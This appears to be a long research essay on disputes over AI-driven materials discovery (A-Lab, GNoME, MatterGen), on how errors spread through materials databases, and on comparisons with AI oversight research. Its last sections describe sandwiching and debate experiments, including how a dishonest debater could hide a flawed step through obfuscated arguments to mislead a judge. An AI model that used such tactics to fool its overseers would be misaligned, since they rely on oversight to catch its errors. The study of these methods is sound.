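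In the revised supplement to the A-Lab paper, Szymanski and colleagues list any earlier report they found of each target or a related material. They found none for 13 of the 57 targets, whereas the original paper counted 52 of 58 as having no earlier report. The two counts aren't exactly comparable, because some of the listed materials have slightly different compositions, but most of the targets that had seemed new no longer do.

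The earlier reports are also unevenly distributed:

| | Not marked as failed | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related material already reported | 38 | 6 | 44 |
| No earlier report found | 4 | 9 | 13 |

The 42 compounds in the first column are the 40 that the A-Lab team had reported as successes and two that formed after people intervened. They include the four that the team now considers inconclusive. The team reported making 86% of the targets with a known relative, but only 31% of those without one.

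This fits the critics' view that A-Lab mostly remade known compounds. It may also mean that compounds nobody has reported are harder to make. Chemists may have tried some of them and never published the failures.

An earlier report of a compound supports the claim that A-Lab made it but weakens the claim that it was new. For instance, Leeman and colleagues thought that KNaTi₂(PO₅)₂ was probably disordered. Szymanski and colleagues cite a 1991 study that found its sodium and potassium mostly or completely ordered. If A-Lab's product has the same order, the prediction was right, but chemists had made the compound 32 years earlier.

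The four products with no earlier report are CaNi(PO₃)₄, KBaGdWO₆, KBaPrWO₆ and Mn₇(P₂O₇)₄. The evidence for these is among the weakest in the set. Leeman and colleagues judged the fits for the last three too poor to support any claim. The expected pattern for CaNi(PO₃)₄ is almost identical to that of a known compound with no calcium, so the match doesn't show that any calcium entered the crystal.

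CaFe₂P₂O₉ is a better candidate for a new compound, and the critics accepted that A-Lab had made it. Another group had found it in nature, as the mineral crocobelonite, and described it before A-Lab's paper was published. According to Szymanski and colleagues, that description appeared after they had submitted the paper. The critics judged novelty by the publication date. If the submission date is used instead, A-Lab may deserve credit for one new compound.

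CaFe₂P₂O₉ also shows what the laboratory's planning software could do. The first four recipes produced no useful amount of the target. At a lower temperature they formed two simpler phosphates, and combining these into the target would have released only 0.008 electronvolts per atom, too little to drive the reaction well. The software searched for ingredients that might avoid these phosphates. One new recipe formed a different intermediate, which could release 0.077 electronvolts per atom by reacting with calcium oxide. Heating that mixture to 1,000 °C gave a powder that was 75% target.

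### What could settle the remaining questions

The team's re-analysis used the original diffraction patterns, so it couldn't recover information those patterns never contained. Neutron measurements could provide some of it, because neutrons scatter from atomic nuclei, and elements with similar numbers of electrons may scatter them quite differently. Leeman and colleagues cite an earlier neutron study of phosphates related to CaNi(PO₃)₄. It found that nickel slightly preferred the smaller of two sites, an arrangement X-rays would barely reveal. Growing a single crystal would also help, since diffraction from one crystal gives more information than diffraction from a powder.

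Another laboratory has tested one of the predictions. In a preprint that Leeman and colleagues cite, Yamamoto and colleagues determined the structure of Ba₆Na₂Ta₂V₂O₁₇ and found that its atomic layers repeat in a different sequence from the predicted one. Chemists had mentioned the compound before, but nobody had determined its structure. A-Lab's team lists the compound among its products, which could be correct even though the predicted structure was wrong.

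### Disputes that brought no correction

The GNoME dispute does not appear to have led to a correction comparable to A-Lab's. According to The Stack, the critics Cheetham and Seshadri suggested that DeepMind's paper reported no new materials. DeepMind stood by its claims and pointed to more than 700 predicted crystals that other researchers had made independently, and a later release of GNoME's list was larger.

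The GNoME paper counted 736 independent matches. These are evidence in its favour, and Leeman and colleagues agreed that DeepMind could fairly count them as a success. But they don't rebut the objection that much of the remaining list consists of artificial orderings.

A fairer test would take every composition on the list that chemists have made since 2021 and count how often the real structure matched the prediction. The 736 matches are the successes in that test, but the number of mismatches is missing. If chemists had made 800 of the compositions, the predictions would look excellent, but if they had made 8,000, mostly with disordered structures, the same 736 matches would support the critics.

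Researchers at Meta and the Georgia Institute of Technology faced a similar challenge from Berend Smit, a computational chemist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, over their predictions of materials for capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Their candidates were metal–organic frameworks, porous crystals in which carbon-based molecules link metal atoms. This dispute was about whether the materials would work, which is often easier to settle than whether a material is new. A laboratory that can make one of the frameworks can pass humid air through it and measure how much carbon dioxide it takes up. Humidity matters because water can compete with carbon dioxide for space in the pores.

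Of all these disputes, including the one over MatterGen's tantalum oxide, only the A-Lab dispute appears to have led to a formal change in the original paper.

### Did science correct itself?

How well science corrected itself depends on whether people noticed the errors, whether the authors acknowledged them, whether the published record changed, and whether anyone settled the underlying scientific questions. The A-Lab case went well on some of these and poorly on others.

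Outsiders noticed the errors quickly, but A-Lab could not have caught them itself. Szymanski and colleagues had trained its refinement program on eight patterns from samples of a single compound, a lithium manganese oxide, and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds. But A-Lab's 57 targets contain 33 elements and fall into 40 structural groups. The program's reward also did not account for whether a known compound was a better explanation of a pattern.

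The laboratory did detect mechanical faults. Over 18 months, the team processed 2,455 samples and recorded an average exception rate of 3.9%, mostly from events such as a robot arm failing to pick something up. Each exception paused the task until a person intervened. But misidentifying a compound did not raise an exception, so the software recorded a success and moved on to the next target.

Ceder conceded within weeks that a person could analyse the samples better, and the team later accepted that four identifications were inconclusive. The team said readers had misunderstood the novelty claim and did not concede that it was wrong. But it also published the list of earlier reports, so readers can easily see how little of the claim remains.

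The correction was substantial but late. The paper itself now has a new title, text, totals and supplement, and an annotated copy shows the edits. Articles that cite the paper aren't automatically corrected with it, and the reviews *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* and *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials* give the original figure of 41 compounds from 58 targets.

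Two years is not unusually slow for such a dispute. In July 2025, *Science* retracted a paper about bacteria that supposedly survived on arsenic instead of phosphorus, 15 years after the paper made headlines. *Science* retracted it because its conclusions were wrong, and Horizons' *Dispute about retracting an article* (2026) called retraction on those grounds a controversial precedent.

There was a reasonable case for correcting the A-Lab paper instead of retracting it. The robots worked, and the planning software sometimes found good recipes. Susan Latturner, the outside expert whom Chemistry World consulted, thought the approach deserved publication in a leading journal even though the analysis had missed the disorder.

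The scientific questions are only partly settled. Science did correct itself on the claim that made the A-Lab paper famous, and nobody now defends the claim that the lab made dozens of materials new to science. The identity of many of the products remains disputed because the two sides define success differently and nobody has made the measurements that could reveal the atomic order in the hardest cases.

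The other disputes give less reason for confidence. GNoME's critics and DeepMind appear neither to have agreed on a test nor to have narrowed their differences, and they would have done one or the other by now if correction worked reliably. Chemistry World (2026) reported a survey in which chemists generally preferred to raise errors privately, so the public record may also be a poor guide to how often they correct one another. A private message may lead to a faster correction, but outsiders can't tell how often it leads to nothing.

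The favourable outcome in A-Lab's case also depended on a few people volunteering a lot of work. Leeman and colleagues discussed all 43 products but declined to provide a full alternative analysis of each, because they considered it the A-Lab team's responsibility to prove its claims. That is fair in principle, but a laboratory that can produce 41 claims in 17 days can easily produce them faster than volunteers can check them.

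### When two years is too long

A-Lab could have repeated its 17-day campaign 46 times between the original publication and the formal correction. At 41 claimed successes each time, it would have produced nearly 1,900 more claims. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, A-Lab now works through experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, while people still have to verify and interpret the results.

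For new materials, a slow correction is usually tolerable, because a chemist who has trusted a wrong prediction can try something else. The same delay would be much more serious for an irreversible decision, such as releasing a powerful AI system, because a correction two years later would improve the record but might come too late to prevent the harm.

People who can't wait for a correction can still use early criticism. By January 2024, anyone deciding whether to rely on A-Lab's results could read a detailed critique by specialists. Even without knowing who was right, they could see that the claims were too uncertain to support an important decision. But some objections are mistaken, and a rule that any public criticism stops a project would let critics block good work. The A-Lab critique deserved attention because it named specific compounds, showed alternative fits and cited earlier reports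 that others could look up.

Most of the delay was also avoidable, because almost all the information the critics needed was available before publication. The diffraction patterns already existed, and so did nearly all the reports of earlier compounds, some of them decades old. A chemist checking ten targets a day could have searched the literature for all 58 in six working days. At that rate, checking GNoME's list would take a century, so the practical choice for a catalogue of that size is to limit the claims until someone has checked more of the entries.

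Helix (2026), a science publication at Northwestern University, describes a team that worked this way. The researchers started from a set of AI predictions, removed compounds with rare or toxic elements, and chose six to try to make. They reported making one new crystal, an oxide of calcium and ruthenium, and checking its structure.

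## How unverified predictions spread through shared databases

While chemists argue over whether a predicted crystal is real, other researchers may already be using it as data. For example, Juelsholt found three ordered versions of the disordered oxide TaCrO₄ in MatterGen's training data. Two came from the Materials Project and one from the Alexandria database, because MatterGen's developers had merged selections from both. MatterGen later proposed the closely related TaCr₂O₆. The developers also released a larger merged list of about 846,000 structures, which other groups now use to check whether their own models' crystals are new.

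### GNoME's structures in the Materials Project

DeepMind published GNoME in November 2023, but most of its structures are still not in the Materials Project. The release notes in the Materials Project's *Database Versions* show how they arrived:

| Date | Change | GNoME entries afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Before 12 December 2024 | First selection | 2,047 |
| 12 December 2024 | First selection withdrawn | 0 |
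| 20 December 2024 | 15,483 added | 15,483 |
| 18 April 2025 | About 30,000 added | 45,608 |
| 8 June 2026 | 74,052 added | About 117,000 |

The latest total, about 117,000, is just under a third of GNoME's 381,000 stable structures. The batches add up to slightly more, perhaps because the project merged or withdrew some entries. Ballmer asked about the missing structures in a thread on the project's forum, *Number of materials in GNoME Explorer*. Staff replied that they were starting with about 119,000 that were stable in r²SCAN, a newer form of DFT, and planned to add the others eventually. The r²SCAN calculation is a useful check on the energies, but like the original calculation, it assumes an ordered crystal at absolute zero, so it can't reveal disorder.

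GNoME entries follow the same "theoretical" rule as the rest of the database, but they also have their own licence, which forbids commercial use. Users must accept it before they can see or download the entries. The licence exists for legal reasons, but it also makes the structures' origin obvious. At first, staff told a forum user called "mole" that they couldn't yet offer the structures through the project's automated download service.

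### Which datasets took them in

Published descriptions of the main training sets don't name GNoME as a source. According to *Are Universal Potentials Ready for Alkali-Ion Battery Kinetics?* (2026), Alexandria began with about 1.9 million materials from the Materials Project, the older AFLOW database, and its developers' own collection. The developers then expanded it by swapping elements and rearranging structures. *ILMlip* (2026) describes a family of models that predict the energies of crystals and the forces on their atoms. Their 110.6 million training structures came from Alexandria, the Materials Project, and OMat24, a collection of crystals pushed out of equilibrium.

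LeMat-Bulk, the reference list behind the LeMat-GenBench benchmark, merges 5.34 million entries from Alexandria, the Materials Project and OQMD. Siron, Djafar and colleagues (2025) mention in *LeMat-Bulk* that the Materials Project had no ytterbium compounds when they copied it. The project had withdrawn those compounds in November 2023 because of faulty energies and added recalculated ones in February 2025, so they must have copied it between those two releases. Only the first two GNoME batches appeared in that period. LeMat-Bulk probably contains few if any of those structures, since it excludes r²SCAN calculations and LeMaterial's *LeMat-Bulk* page offers it under a licence that allows commercial use.

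Researchers can't always trace where an entry came from. Siron and colleagues complain that Alexandria doesn't make clear which of its materials came from the Materials Project, AFLOW or its own generated structures. The Energy-GNoME database, a selection of candidates for energy technology, certainly used GNoME, and its *Material Viewer* repeats the non-commercial licence.

There is little evidence that GNoME's structures have spread widely through training data. The better-documented problems involve ordered versions of disordered crystals that were already in the databases.

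### Errors in the databases

In February 2019, the Materials Project added more than 47,000 entries. Staff said most were ordered versions of disordered structures in the ICSD. Ordering the structures was a sensible way to prepare them for DFT, but anyone who later searched the database for compounds with no experimental match could mistake such an entry for an undiscovered material.

The A-Lab team may have made this mistake. Yamazaki and colleagues give the Materials Project identifiers of 22 A-Lab targets with known disordered versions. Sixteen of these identifiers fall between mp-1215826 and mp-1228067 and run in roughly reverse alphabetical order by formula, which suggests that the entries joined the database in one batch. If that was the 2019 batch, the A-Lab team's "theoretical" targets included compounds that database staff had derived from known crystals. The release notes don't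 list individual entries, so this is an inference.

The "experimental" label can be wrong too. In March 2025, the Materials Project listed a tantalum–chromium oxide, Ta₂CrO₆ (entry mp-21512), as experimentally verified with the rutile structure. Juelsholt considers this an error, because the rutile structure distorts when tantalum makes up more than 65% of the metal atoms, and in Ta₂CrO₆ it makes up 66.7%. The margin is small, so the objection depends on how precisely chemists know that limit. The Materials Project links to the Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre's database, which contains the same error, so a user who followed the link to check the entry would have found apparent confirmation. The error does not appear in the ICSD.

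A-Lab's Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ involved a different kind of error. Szymanski and colleagues removed it from their count because it was in the training data, and a compound that a system has trained on is a poor test of how well the system handles unfamiliar ones.

### How the loop works

Ordered versions of disordered crystals can multiply as follows:

1. A database team writes down an ordered version of a known disordered crystal so that DFT can handle it.
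2. A generator trained on the database learns to put similar elements on separate sites.
3. The generator proposes a different ordering, and DFT gives it a low energy.
4. A novelty check that recognises only exact orderings finds no match.
5. The database team adds the structure, and the next generator trains on it.

Swapping similar elements barely changes a crystal's energy, so a low energy is easy to achieve in the third step. Song and colleagues, whose AI agents had searched for rules of crystal plausibility, rearranged the elements in 23 GNoME entries and 10 experimental crystals. This raised the energy by a median of 0.0001 eV per atom in the GNoME entries and 0.036 eV per atom in the experimental crystals. In 18 of the 23 GNoME entries, the orderings were interchangeable in energy below 300 K, roughly room temperature. The researchers had picked entries that broke one of their rules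 and contained similar elements, so the proportion can't be generalized to the whole list. But the result shows how one disordered crystal can give rise to many apparently stable ordered ones.

For the fourth step, Siron and colleagues generated many ordered arrangements of a few disordered compounds and tested whether software could identify them as the same material. The matching tool in pymatgen, a widely used software library, matched none of them. MatterGen's disorder-aware tool matched 87% on average. However, it compares structures in pairs, so removing duplicates from LeMat-Bulk with it would have taken more than a year of computing. The team instead used a method that took minutes but matched only 10% of the disordered test cases.

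Even a good matching tool can't identify a known crystal that is missing from the list it searches. *CrystalDiT* (2025) used the pymatgen tool to compare its model's output only with the model's own training set. MatterGen's own reference list includes disordered ICSD crystals, but access to them requires a licence. *CrystalGRW* (2025) reports a novelty check without them. *Inverse Materials Design via Joint Generation of Crystal Structures* (2026) used MatterGen's better matching tool, but with the public list, which also omits them.

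The fifth step already happens on a large scale. Alexandria's developers used a generative model to propose 119 million candidates and added 1.3 million of them to the database after DFT calculations, according to *AI-Driven Expansion and Application of the Alexandria Database*. They hope that models trained on the database will create a "positive feedback loop". In *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026) then gave an AI agent the database and a generative model trained on it. The agent designed a material for solar cells and compared it with new structures from the generative model. The agent had one check on whether a chemist could make a material, and it rejected an earlier candidate because synthesizing it would release too little energy.

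So far, the loop doesn't seem to have filled Alexandria with compounds that would be disordered in reality. The neural network that estimates disorder from a formula predicts that 37–43% of Alexandria's stable compounds are disordered, about half the rate for GNoME. Alexandria's developers find this reassuring because the share of disordered crystals in the ICSD is similar, but the ICSD records those crystals as disordered, whereas Alexandria represents every compound as ordered. If the network is right, 65,000 to 75,000 of Alexandria's 175,000 stable compounds are listed with the wrong arrangement of atoms. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of this rate before and after each round of generated additions, which is needed to find out whether the loop is making the problem worse.

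Unverified predictions can also make a real discovery look already known. Song, Pang and Cheng (2026), in *Probing the limits of materials design via a comprehensive crystal database*, merged 55 databases into a collection called MateriaViva and concluded that 55–100% of the structures from programs that design crystals to order were not new. But only 2.4% of its 14.6 million crystals come from experimental databases, so a "known" crystal may be one that nobody has made. They also defined a match broadly, counting any crystal with the same composition, and any with the same symmetry and the same ratios between its elements, even if the elements differ.

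### How delay multiplies the copies

A simple formula shows why slow correction matters:

errors copied = error rate × entries reused per month × months until correction

Suppose that 5% of entries are wrong and that researchers copy 10,000 entries a month into new datasets. If correction takes 26 months, about as long as A-Lab's did, they copy 0.05 × 10,000 × 26 = 13,000 errors, counting repeated copies of the same error. If correction takes two months, they copy 1,000. If correction takes 26 months and reuse doubles every six months because datasets copy from one another, the total is about 78,000. The error rate and the reuse figures are invented for illustration.

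For materials databases, only the delay in correcting errors has been measured, and only in particular cases. In 2019, the Materials Project's website showed energies above the hull that were wrong by more than 0.05 eV per atom for about 7% of materials. Staff fixed the problem about two weeks after the release. They took three months to withdraw faulty calculations from the February 2019 batch, although the underlying fault was older. Staff can find mistakes like these by checking their own calculations, but they need to compare predictions with experiments to find out that a compound is actually disordered, which may take much longer.

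The error rate in shared databases is mostly unknown, and Juelsholt says this is true of mistakes like mp-21512. Reeves-McLaren and Moth-Lund Christensen (2026), in *Data integrity in materials science in the era of AI*, cite studies that found basic inaccuracies in 20–30% of analyses across common measurement techniques. Those studies covered published analyses, not database entries, and an inaccurate analysis can still identify the right crystal.

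Nobody appears to have measured monthly reuse either. *Accelerated data-driven materials science with the Materials Project* (2025) reports that the Materials Project has more than 600,000 users, but a user count doesn't measure how many entries they copy. In MateriaViva, 98.7% of the Materials Project's crystals also appear in at least one other database, but this overlap doesn't show who copied from whom, or how quickly.

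The formula also assumes that copying stops once someone corrects the original, but many researchers work from fixed copies. *CrystalREPA* (2026) describes training on MP-20, an extract of the Materials Project, with its original split into training and test data. A correction to the Materials Project won't reach a fixed copy like this unless someone rebuilds it, so the relevant delay lasts until people stop using the old copy.

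### Remedies and how well they work

The Materials Project dates its releases and, since 2019, has withdrawn doubtful entries from searches without deleting them. Researchers can still look up a withdrawn entry that a paper cites, and staff can reverse a withdrawal, as they did for 736 materials in December 2024. People who read the release notes can therefore follow corrections easily, but there don't seem to be any figures on how many users then repeat their work.

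MateriaViva records the source and method of every value. These records have already revealed that some databases that seemed to confirm each other's results had taken them from the same calculation. Without these records, a copied error could look like two independent findings.

Tools that recognise disorder have better evidence, including the 87% matching rate of MatterGen's software. But that test used arrangements with identical compositions, and the same software failed to match TaCr₂O₆ to its known relative, which has different proportions of the elements. The family-tree method of Yamazaki and colleagues allows the proportions to vary. It uses labels from *SWORD* (2026) that describe ordered and disordered crystals in a single notation. That notation has also been used to remove duplicates from the ICSD, which could provide a cleaner reference list.

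The simplest way to vet data before training is to select by origin. MP-20, for example, includes only materials that originated in the ICSD. This excludes freely invented compounds but may still admit ordered versions of disordered ICSD crystals. Vetting the calculations makes the energies more consistent. Siron and colleagues found that only 1% of duplicate entries with compatible DFT settings differed by more than 0.25 eV per atom, compared with more than 10% when one duplicate had incompatible settings. However, there seems to be no direct test of whether a generator trained on vetted data proposes fewer false discoveries.

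### Whether a labelled prediction is an error

A database entry marked "theoretical" gives an arrangement of atoms and a computed energy for a compound that may never have been made. The arrangement and the energy can both be correct even if the real crystal is disordered. On this view, researchers who copy the entry aren't spreading an error, and the fault lies with anyone who presents it as a discovery.

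This argument is strong for models like those in *ILMlip*, which learn the energy of whatever arrangement they are given. Unrealistic crystals are useful training examples for them, and OMat24's developers deliberately included millions. The argument is weaker for generators, which use the same entries to learn what a plausible crystal looks like. *Generative AI for Crystal Structures* (2025) notes that such models reproduce the limitations of the DFT calculations behind their training data. A "theoretical" label doesn't prevent this if developers remove it before training or train on all entries alike.

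The defence also requires the label to stay with the entry, and even specialists lose track of where entries came from. Yamazaki and colleagues describe A-Lab's targets as GNoME compounds, although the targets came from the Materials Project.

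## The critiques compared with debate and sandwiching experiments

If specialists can lose track of where a prediction came from, most other people can only decide whose account of it to believe. AI safety researchers have run experiments on people in that position. The experiments use questions with known answers, so researchers can measure whether a method of oversight makes people's judgements more accurate, which nobody could do in the materials disputes.

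### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021. The name refers to the position of the AI model, which knows more than the people supervising it and less than the experts who grade the result. An experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers choose a task at which specialists succeed but unaided non-experts and the model often fail.
2. Non-experts do the task with the model's help, using the oversight method on trial.
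3. The researchers may adjust the method and repeat the second step, but they don't consult the specialists.
4. The specialists, or an answer key based on their knowledge, grade the results.

Bowman and colleagues tried the simplest possible method, letting people chat with an unreliable model. The tasks were exam questions from many subjects and questions about long texts that participants had little time to read. People with the model did substantially better than either the people or the model alone.

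That result may be weak evidence of people's ability to catch a model's mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that on the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. Suppose someone knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, scoring 55%, while the model is right 60% of the time, both on questions the person knows and on those they don't. With this strategy, the person would score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 76% without evaluating anything the model wrote. The advantage over the model alone disappears once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

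### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a different method. Two AI systems receive a question and take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. During training, one system's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

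The first test in "AI safety via debate" used images of handwritten digits. Two programs competed to convince a classifier that could see only a few pixels of each image. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

Irving and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument for debate. A judge limited to quick calculations can check a supplied answer to any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe is far larger.

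The extra power comes from narrowing the question. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes debaters who repeatedly pick out a flaw in one part of the opponent's argument, until the remaining question is simple enough for a person to judge. The argument over A-Lab's Mg₃NiO₄ narrowed in much the same way, to the diffraction peak that ordering should produce near 21.1°. Someone with no training can see that the pattern has no peak there. They would have to trust that ordering produces the peak, but in a debate the other side has a strong reason to object if that step is wrong.

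Some disputes can't be narrowed down like this. In MgTi₂NiO₆, ordering would only slightly change the heights of peaks that appear either way, so no simple observation settles whether the compound is ordered.

Debate can also fail if a dishonest debater spreads an argument over so many steps that the opponent can't find the faulty one in a reasonable time, which theorists call the obfuscated arguments problem. Li and colleagues deal with it by penalising fragile arguments, letting the opponent win by showing that small errors would overturn the conclusion. Suppose a debater argues that most papers on a topic support some conclusion, and puts the share at two thirds. If no more than half support it, the debater must have misdescribed at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of all the papers. An opponent who checks one of the claimed supporting papers at random then has at least a (1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4 chance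 of finding a misdescribed one. But if the debater claims that 50 papers out of 99 support the conclusion, a single error overturns the majority, and the opponent may have to check all 50 to find it.

By this standard, the claim that A-Lab made most of its 58 targets was easy to test. The team reported 41 successes and needed 30 for a majority. If the claim was false, at least 12 of the 41 were wrong. In that case, one random check would have had at least a 29% chance of finding an error, and five would have had at least an 84% chance.

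However, the theory takes the human's answer to each small question as given. In the materials disputes, experts disagreed about many of the small questions too.

### Who played which part

The A-Lab dispute has a rough counterpart for every role in the two protocols:

| Role | In the experiments | In the A-Lab dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Model | An AI system that knows more than its supervisors | A-Lab's planning and analysis software |
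| Non-expert supervisors | People without training in the subject | Journalists, and readers from other fields |
| Expert graders | Specialists who take part only at the end | Leeman and colleagues |
| Debaters | Two AI systems of similar ability | Leeman and colleagues against the A-Lab team |
| Judge | Someone who knows less than the debaters | *Nature*'s editors and reviewers, and the readers |

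In debate and sandwiching experiments, the answer key comes from someone with no part in the argument. In this dispute, Leeman and colleagues argued one side and also wrote an answer key, and the A-Lab team wrote a different one. A reader who accepted all 40 successes that remained after the team removed one compound would be right about 36 of them (90%) by the team's corrected count, but at most three (8%) by the critics' count.

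Nobody assigned sides in the A-Lab dispute either. In most debate experiments, the organisers tell one debater to defend an answer they know is false. The A-Lab team and its critics argued for what they believed, and each could be partly right. The critics could also agree with the team, and they accepted that A-Lab had made CaFe₂P₂O₉.

The critics chose which paper to examine, after its published patterns had made one of them suspicious. We therefore know how they treated a paper that looked doubtful, but not how often they would have objected to a sound one. An experiment can measure such false alarms by including correct answers among the items.

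The AI systems took no part in the argument, so the dispute is no evidence about systems that can answer their critics. A-Lab's software produced recipes and fitted patterns, and people wrote and defended the paper. No one recorded what readers believed before and after the critique, so we also can't tell whether it made them more accurate or simply more sceptical.

Before the first objections appeared, readers had only the A-Lab team's side. This resembles consultancy, the usual baseline for debate experiments. In consultancy, one system argues for one answer and the judge questions it. The A-Lab paper is closer to a variant called open consultancy, in which the system argues for whichever answer it prefers.

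### Debates before human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found the largest gains for human judges among the recent experiments, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological topics such as nuclear fusion and exoplanets. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. The judges, who were members of the public, chose a statement and rated their confidence, then answered again after reading the debate. In the consultancy group, each judge instead questioned a single copy that defended one of the statements, sometimes the false one.

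The study had 507 human judges in five experiments. The main comparison involves 172 of them:

| | Debate (92 judges) | Consultancy (80 judges) |
|---|---|---|
| Right beforehand | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Right afterwards | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Average confidence, out of 100 | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

The best evidence for debate is how judges changed their minds. After debate, nearly five times as many judges moved towards the truth as away from it, whereas consultancy moved judges in both directions about equally. Consultancy also raised judges' confidence the most, although it didn't improve their accuracy.

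The final scores are less impressive. Judges in the debate group got 53 of 92 debates right, and coin tosses would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The debate group finished 8.9 percentage points ahead of the consultancy group, but the standard error of that difference is about 7.6 points. Debate clearly improved on what these judges had believed, but the sample is too small to show how much better it is than consultancy.

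Combining judges' votes improved accuracy further. When the researchers grouped judges of the same debate in threes and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate brought no additional improvement.

The results for AI judges were mixed. With no beliefs planted in advance, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the larger models already knew most of the answers. In panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up their view more often when it was correct than when it was wrong. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

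As in the human results, a reader who had seen only the A-Lab paper had good reason to feel informed and few ways to notice a mistake. The critique supplied the missing information. But many of the questions in the experiment were easier to settle than an argument about atomic order. One false statement implied that nobody had built a working supersonic airliner, so the opposing debater only had to mention Concorde. In the A-Lab dispute, both sides accepted most of the facts and disagreed about what those facts proved.

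The answer key also has a weakness, because the researchers wrote the statements themselves and no specialists checked them. One background statement they treated as true is that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs, which a specialist might well dispute.

### When a critic is worth hearing

In the materials disputes, the critics knew more about crystal structures than most of their audience. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that whether debate helps at all depends on this kind of advantage.

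This experiment resembles the A-Lab dispute more closely than assigned-side debate does. One model proposes an answer and argues for it. A second copy of that model, the critic, chooses whether to agree and gives its reasons. A weaker model then judges whether the proposed answer is correct. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the judge receives only the proposer's answer and argument. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and a program could check every answer.

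The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones. A judge that accepts everything therefore scores badly even if most answers are correct. They also recorded how often judges did their own checking when they reached a correct verdict:

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge did its own checking: consultancy → debate |
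|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

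With a simpler prompt, the first gain shrank to 7.3 points but remained significant.

The debaters solved more problems than the judge in all five pairs, but debate helped in only three, so greater ability at the task wasn't enough. In those three pairs the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, an advantage it practically lacked in the other two. The judges in those two pairs also checked less themselves once a critic appeared, and tended to summarise the critic's opinion as if it were testimony. Five pairs are too few to separate these two explanations, or to rule out that the three successful pairs were simply more capable.

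Earlier experiments fit the same explanation. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate has done best when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, and its advantage has usually shrunk when the judge could see everything.

The A-Lab critics easily met the first requirement, since they could recognise a known mixed oxide where a general reader saw only a good fit. It is less clear whether their audience met the second. *Nature* had independent reviewers assess the A-Lab team's new analysis, but most readers of news reports about the dispute could only compare the two groups' reputations.

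Debate and the chemists' critique also had the same main benefit, which was catching wrong claims. In the three successful pairs, debate cut the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed how often the judge rejected right ones. The chemists' critique led to the withdrawal of claims, though nobody can measure how many sound claims it wrongly cast doubt on.

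Unlike in the A-Lab dispute, nearly all the benefit in the experiment came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument changed few verdicts. The later replies in the A-Lab dispute mattered because they contained new evidence, such as the team's refits by hand and the 1991 study of KNaTi₂(PO₅)₂. The models in the experiment were given the whole problem at the start, so they could add arguments but no new measurements.

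### Checking that makes people surer of a mistake

Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, can lead people to make the same mistake that the critics found in A-Lab's analysis. Recchia and colleagues tested how this bias affects people who know that an AI system is usually right.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered alone, then talked to a language model and answered again. The researchers had asked the model the questions directly beforehand, and it had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly.

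The conversations raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but adopting the model's original answers would have scored 75%. Half of the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. This made no significant difference overall, but this group did better on the questions that the model had got wrong. That last comparison was unplanned, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

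The second study gave 106 paid freelancers far more time. Each person answered 48 questions, reading the model's answer and then spending about 20 minutes per question researching it online. Half also received a list of research questions that the model had written for checking its answer. They averaged 73% accuracy, compared with 74% for those without the list. Ten other people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main study.

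Online research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. They apparently took any confirmed detail as support for the whole answer. The same can happen with a diffraction pattern, because a powder with the right elements in nearly the right structure will match a prediction in many details, including ones that a known compound would match equally well.

The chemists avoided this trap by fitting known compounds first. That seems to explain their success better than the time they spent, since Recchia's freelancers had hours of research time in total and did no better than the model. But the chemists may have had the opposite bias, because they suspected from the start that A-Lab was wrong and preferred the known compound when the pattern was inconclusive.

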